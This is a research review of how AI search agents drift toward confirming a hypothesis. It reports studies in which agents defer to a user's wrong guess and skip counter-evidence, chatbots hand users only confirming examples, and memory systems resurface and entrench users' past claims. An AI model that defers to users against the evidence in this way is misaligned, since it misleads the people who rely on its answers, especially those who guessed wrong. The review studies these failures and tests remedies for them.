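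Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Fable 5, because it returned many empty responses, more in one condition than in the other.

The two GPT-5.6 models failed mainly because their searches didn't retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna retrieved at least one document supporting the right author in 76% of runs without the guess, but in only 20.5% of runs with it. The guess also raised the share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong author's name from 14% to 79%. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax opened it in about two-thirds of runs, but in 45% of those runs it still seems to have given the wrong author.

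Opus 5 also used the suggested name more often, in 29% of queries instead of 16%, but lost no accuracy. It evidently ran enough other searches to find evidence on both sides.

The search tool matched keywords, so these results are not evidence about embeddings. A dense retriever might have also returned the right author's documents, since they describe the same work, or it might have favored the wrong author's name just as strongly. Researchers could find out by changing only the search tool.

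The agents may also have been deferring to the user rather than protecting a hypothesis. When the models wrote down their own guess before searching, changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only clear change was GLM-5's improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the models' guesses differed in content from the user's and were not always wrong.

Deference also helps when the user is right. A correct guess raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Luna's accuracy rose 30.5 points with correct guesses and fell 43.5 with wrong ones, so in this test its deference would help on average if users were right more than about 59% of the time (43.5 / 74). Even then, it would make answers less accurate for users who guess wrong, who most need checking.

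### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six of the models, always with the user's wrong guess in place. The first was to search explicitly for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess | Change when told to search for counter-evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
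|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The first instruction worked better in every case. The second applies only to candidates the agent has already seen, so an agent that has retrieved documents for just one author can follow it without searching further. This probably explains why the second instruction helped Luna and Sol less.

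Reading more counter-evidence did not reliably make answers more accurate. With the first instruction, the share of runs in which GLM-5 opened counter-evidence rose by only 1.5 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by 30.1 points. MiniMax's share rose by 7.0 points, and it became less accurate. The instruction seems to have changed how GLM-5 weighed evidence it was already reading, while MiniMax weighed evidence poorly and reading more didn't fix that. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. A developer would have to test an instruction on the particular model and measure final answers rather than how many opposing documents the agent opens.

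### The first result and the first direction

Agents that open only a few results depend heavily on the ranking. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page always contained the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents. Ranking the document with the wrong answer above the one with the right answer made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points. The tenth model had too many missing responses to judge.

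Opus 5, which had resisted the user's wrong guess, was among the nine. It gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. When the models received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two settings also differ in other ways, including how much evidence the models could read. Still, a ranking preference could affect an agent's answer by changing which document comes first, even if it is too small to change which documents make the top ten.

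An agent's previous search steps can also keep it on an unproductive route. Xiao and Yu gave agents a made-up history of either ten fruitless search steps or ten neutral ones. Compared with the neutral history, the fruitless one made Qwen3-Next 63.5 percentage points less likely to switch to the route that led to the answer. Seven other models became 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch, and MiniMax was unaffected.

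The same habit appears in more realistic tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that AI research agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions required a minimum amount of early exploration. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified failed searches by the first mistake that the agent could not recover from. That mistake was a poor choice of direction in about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and in about 6% on GAIA, which tests a wider range of tasks. On BrowseComp, agents that investigated specific candidates but seldom changed direction succeeded only 25% of the time. Success was highest among agents that investigated candidates and also changed direction.

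Zhou and colleagues therefore built a system that proposes up to five hypotheses before committing to any. It investigates each one in a separate search with a limited budget, reports the evidence for and against it, and then compares the reports. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer scored 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once. The hypotheses helped more on a forecasting test, where the same model scored 39.8% with them and 35.4% with the best of five ordinary searches. With Kimi K2.5, the system also made fewer tool calls, about 133 per question compared with about 205 for five full searches.

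On a contested question, separate searches for "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad" would work much like the multi-query methods described earlier, except that an agent would compare the two sets of evidence before writing.

### What selected data does to a learner

One-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons well about it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a version of Wason's game with a chatbot, GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another example, and the researchers varied how it chose these examples.

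| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Give random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Be agreeable | 11.8% | Not compared here |
| Give examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot were about as unlikely to find the rule, and about as overconfident, as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Neither chatbot had to give false information to mislead them. When someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", 8-10-12 was a correct example of the real rule, but it could not show that the guess was too narrow.

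The clearest contrast is with random examples. The 5.7-point gap in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. Nobody played without a chatbot, so "suppressed" here means lower than in the other conditions. More people dropped out of the random condition, but not enough to explain its higher discovery rate. Even if 16% had dropped out and all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25%.

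Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule. Suppose hypotheses A and B seem equally likely, and a certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. Seeing it raises belief in A from 50% to 80%, and not seeing it lowers that belief to 20%. If someone guesses A and the chatbot picks examples as though A were true, the person's average belief in A becomes 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Likewise, the average belief in B rises to 68% for someone who guesses B.

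Suppose half of people guess A, half guess B, and each person sees examples chosen because they fit that person's guess. If people treat these examples as independent evidence, they all become more certain, but the average belief in A stays at exactly 50%, so the group has learned nothing. If the examples were drawn from the real world instead, people in both halves would on average move toward the truth.

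A search agent risks the same mistake if it bases its query on its guess and then counts the results as independent evidence. The effect should be weaker than in the game, because the retriever can return only existing documents and usually includes some that contradict the guess.

### How a small tilt can add up

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter with a real retriever. Tang and colleagues measured gaps in lean between opposite queries, and a gap of 0.025 is near the low end of their results. If the collection is balanced and the retriever has no fixed preference, each list leans toward its query's side by half the gap, or 0.0125. In a list of ten, that is an average surplus of 0.125 agreeing documents.

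Now suppose an agent starts out undecided, runs five searches worded to favor one side, and reads every result. Each document takes a side and provides independent evidence, and each agreeing document beyond an even split doubles the odds that the agent gives to that side. Then

odds after n searches = starting odds × 2^(surplus per search × n)

Five searches give a surplus of 0.625 documents, which turns odds of 1:1 into 1.54:1, or a belief of about 61%. If the lists instead split 55 to 45 on average, the surplus is one document per search, and after five searches the odds are 32:1 and the belief is about 97%. Because the collection is balanced, the agent has learned nothing about which side is right.

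The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Belief with a gap of 0.025 | Belief with a 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 61% | 97% |
| Half of each later list repeats documents already read | 56% | 89% |
| Each surplus document raises the odds by 10% instead of doubling them | 51% | 62% |
| The agent subtracts the surplus its queries cause | 50% | 50% |

Doubling is almost certainly too strong. If an agent read 50 documents drawn at random from a balanced collection, one side would typically lead by five or six just by chance. Under the doubling rule, that lead alone would make the agent about 97% sure that side was right. Overreacting to chance would be a worse problem for such an agent than a slight tilt in its retriever.

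The calculation also holds the queries fixed. If growing confidence led the agent to write more slanted queries, the surplus would grow from one search to the next. No published study appears to have measured how quickly this happens with a dense retriever.

The last row shows the effect of discounting for selection. If an agent expects its query to return 5.5 agreeing documents out of ten, that split should not change its confidence in its hypothesis, and an even split should count as slight evidence against it. To make this correction, the agent needs to know how strongly its search favors each side.

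### Correcting for what the agent did not read

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Xiao and Yu) offers a way to estimate this slant from outside the agent. The method starts with a fixed pool of documents, each scored from −1 to +1 for the side it supports. The average score of the documents the agent read may differ from the average for the whole pool, and the method estimates the whole-pool average from the record of a search.

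A model first predicts every document's score, including those the agent never opens. When the agent does open a document, the method compares the prediction with the real score and uses the error to adjust the estimate:

raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) Σₜ (yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool of N documents, and K is the maximum number of rounds. In round t, the agent reads a document with score yₜ and predicted score mₜ. The search reaches round t with probability sₜ, and the agent chooses this document with probability pₜ. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to read, because they represent similar documents it missed.

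Suppose a pool has five articles for nuclear energy (+1) and five against (−1), so its average is 0. The agent reads one article. It has a 16% chance of choosing each supporting article and a 4% chance of choosing each opposing one, so what it reads averages +0.6. If all the predictions are 0, a supporting article gives an estimate of 1 / (10 × 0.16) = 0.625, and an opposing one gives −1 / (10 × 0.04) = −2.5. The agent reads a supporting article 80% of the time and an opposing one 20% of the time, so the estimates average 0, the correct answer.

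No single estimate in this example is correct, though, and −2.5 isn't even on the scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit the estimate to the range from −1 to +1 and move it toward the average prediction:

final estimate = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)

With λ at 0.5, the two estimates in the example become 0.31 and −0.5. They now average +0.15 instead of 0, but they vary much less.

The team tested the method on a public research agent, Open Deep Research, using 36 tasks about debatable claims. After the agent had read two documents, their average stance differed from the pool's average by 0.573. The corrected estimate was off by 0.229, 60.1% less. Most of this improvement came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.240 without using anything the agent read. On 200 medical questions, where the predictions were less useful than the documents the agent read, the full method reduced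 the error by 9.2%.

The original error of 0.573 only partly reflects slant, because two documents chosen at random from a balanced pool, each scored +1 or −1, would miss the average by about 0.5. Reordering the pool gives better evidence of slant. When the team put supporting documents first instead of opposing ones, the average stance of what the agent read changed by 0.585, while the corrected estimate changed by only 0.075.

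The order of the documents can still have a large effect on the agent when the corrected figures show no difference. If an agent reads documents averaging +0.6 under one ranking and −0.6 under the other, the ranking has changed its evidence by 1.2. A perfect correction would turn both figures into 0, because both rankings draw on the same pool. Xiao and colleagues prove in general that an estimate that recovers the pool's average however the agent searches cannot also measure the effect of a change in the search.

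Measuring that requires changing the search and running it again, which the team did in 4,800 runs. The agent either chose its documents or received random ones, and either decided when to stop or always read ten. When the team repeated the runs, the effect of letting the agent choose documents was moderately consistent, but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was not. Differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of choosing documents (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models).

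The method requires the probability that the agent would open each document. Commercial systems do not publish these probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues had to replace the public agent's search tool to record them. If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, the method can give only a range. With 20% of the pool out of reach, that range is 0.4 points wide on a scale 2 points wide. The target is also the average of the chosen pool, so any slant in the pool also slants the target.

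### When memory returns the user's own opinion

Many agents keep notes from past conversations and retrieve those that seem related to a new request. This is another way a searcher's opinion can affect the evidence an agent gathers. Someone who once said that nuclear energy is dangerous may later ask a neutral question about power plants, and the agent may retrieve the old remark along with its other evidence.

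*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on questions such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, asked by a user who had earlier mentioned that a teacher said it was. On questions of fact like this one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.3% of the time without memory and 56.3% to 63.4% of the time with it, depending on the system. Retrieval cannot be the only cause of the drop, because accuracy also fell to 61.7% when the model received the whole earlier conversation.

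Xiang and colleagues also looked at cases where the user's past preference conflicted with evidence from the same conversation. With a system called LightMem, the search returned only the preference in 89% of cases, and Qwen3-8B got none of those right. This could mean that the retriever favors agreement, but LightMem may have failed to store the evidence. With A-Mem, the search always returned both the preference and the evidence, but the model was right only 26% of the time. Across these two systems and a third, about 61% of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory.

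Instructions had mixed effects here too. Telling the model to use memory only where appropriate raised accuracy on the conflict cases by 31.6 points when it had the full conversation, but made the model worse at using preferences that applied. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

An agent can also turn a user's opinion into a lasting instruction. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, 2026) had users make a claim in one conversation and ask related questions in a new one. Only the notes the agent had chosen to save carried over. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The notes themselves seem to matter, because a strong instruction not to save claims brought the rate back to the level of runs with no saved note. However, agents may save the claims they already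 find convincing, which would exaggerate the difference.

Newer models did much better. The rate fell from 71% with GPT-5.5 to 15% with GPT-6-Sol in one of the two agent frameworks, and from 53% to 13% in the other. Editing the saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation.

An agent's memory can also make one claim look like several. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that only read their notes with agents that wrote a new note after each search. Writing notes filled the search results with restatements of the original claim, which crowded out a later correction and kept doing so over 30 further searches. Only reading notes changed almost nothing.

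Li and colleagues reduced the problem by tracking where each note came from, allowing only one note per source into the results, and excluding notes that a verified correction had replaced. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. The test identified the verified correction for the system, but an ordinary agent would have to work out which record it was.

Notes that record conclusions instead of evidence can stop an agent from checking again. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an agent that tried rebalancing its training data once, got a worse result and noted that rebalancing doesn't help. The note then kept it from trying other versions that might have worked. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, address this by storing several possible conclusions, each with a probability p. When new evidence of strength e supports one of them, its probability becomes

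new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − e)

With p and e both at 0.5, the probability rises to 0.75, and a second piece of evidence raises it to 0.875. The alternatives remain under consideration, but the formula treats each piece of evidence as independent. If the second piece is the agent's own summary of the first, it should not raise the probability. A system that used this formula would also need to track sources, as Li and colleagues' system does.
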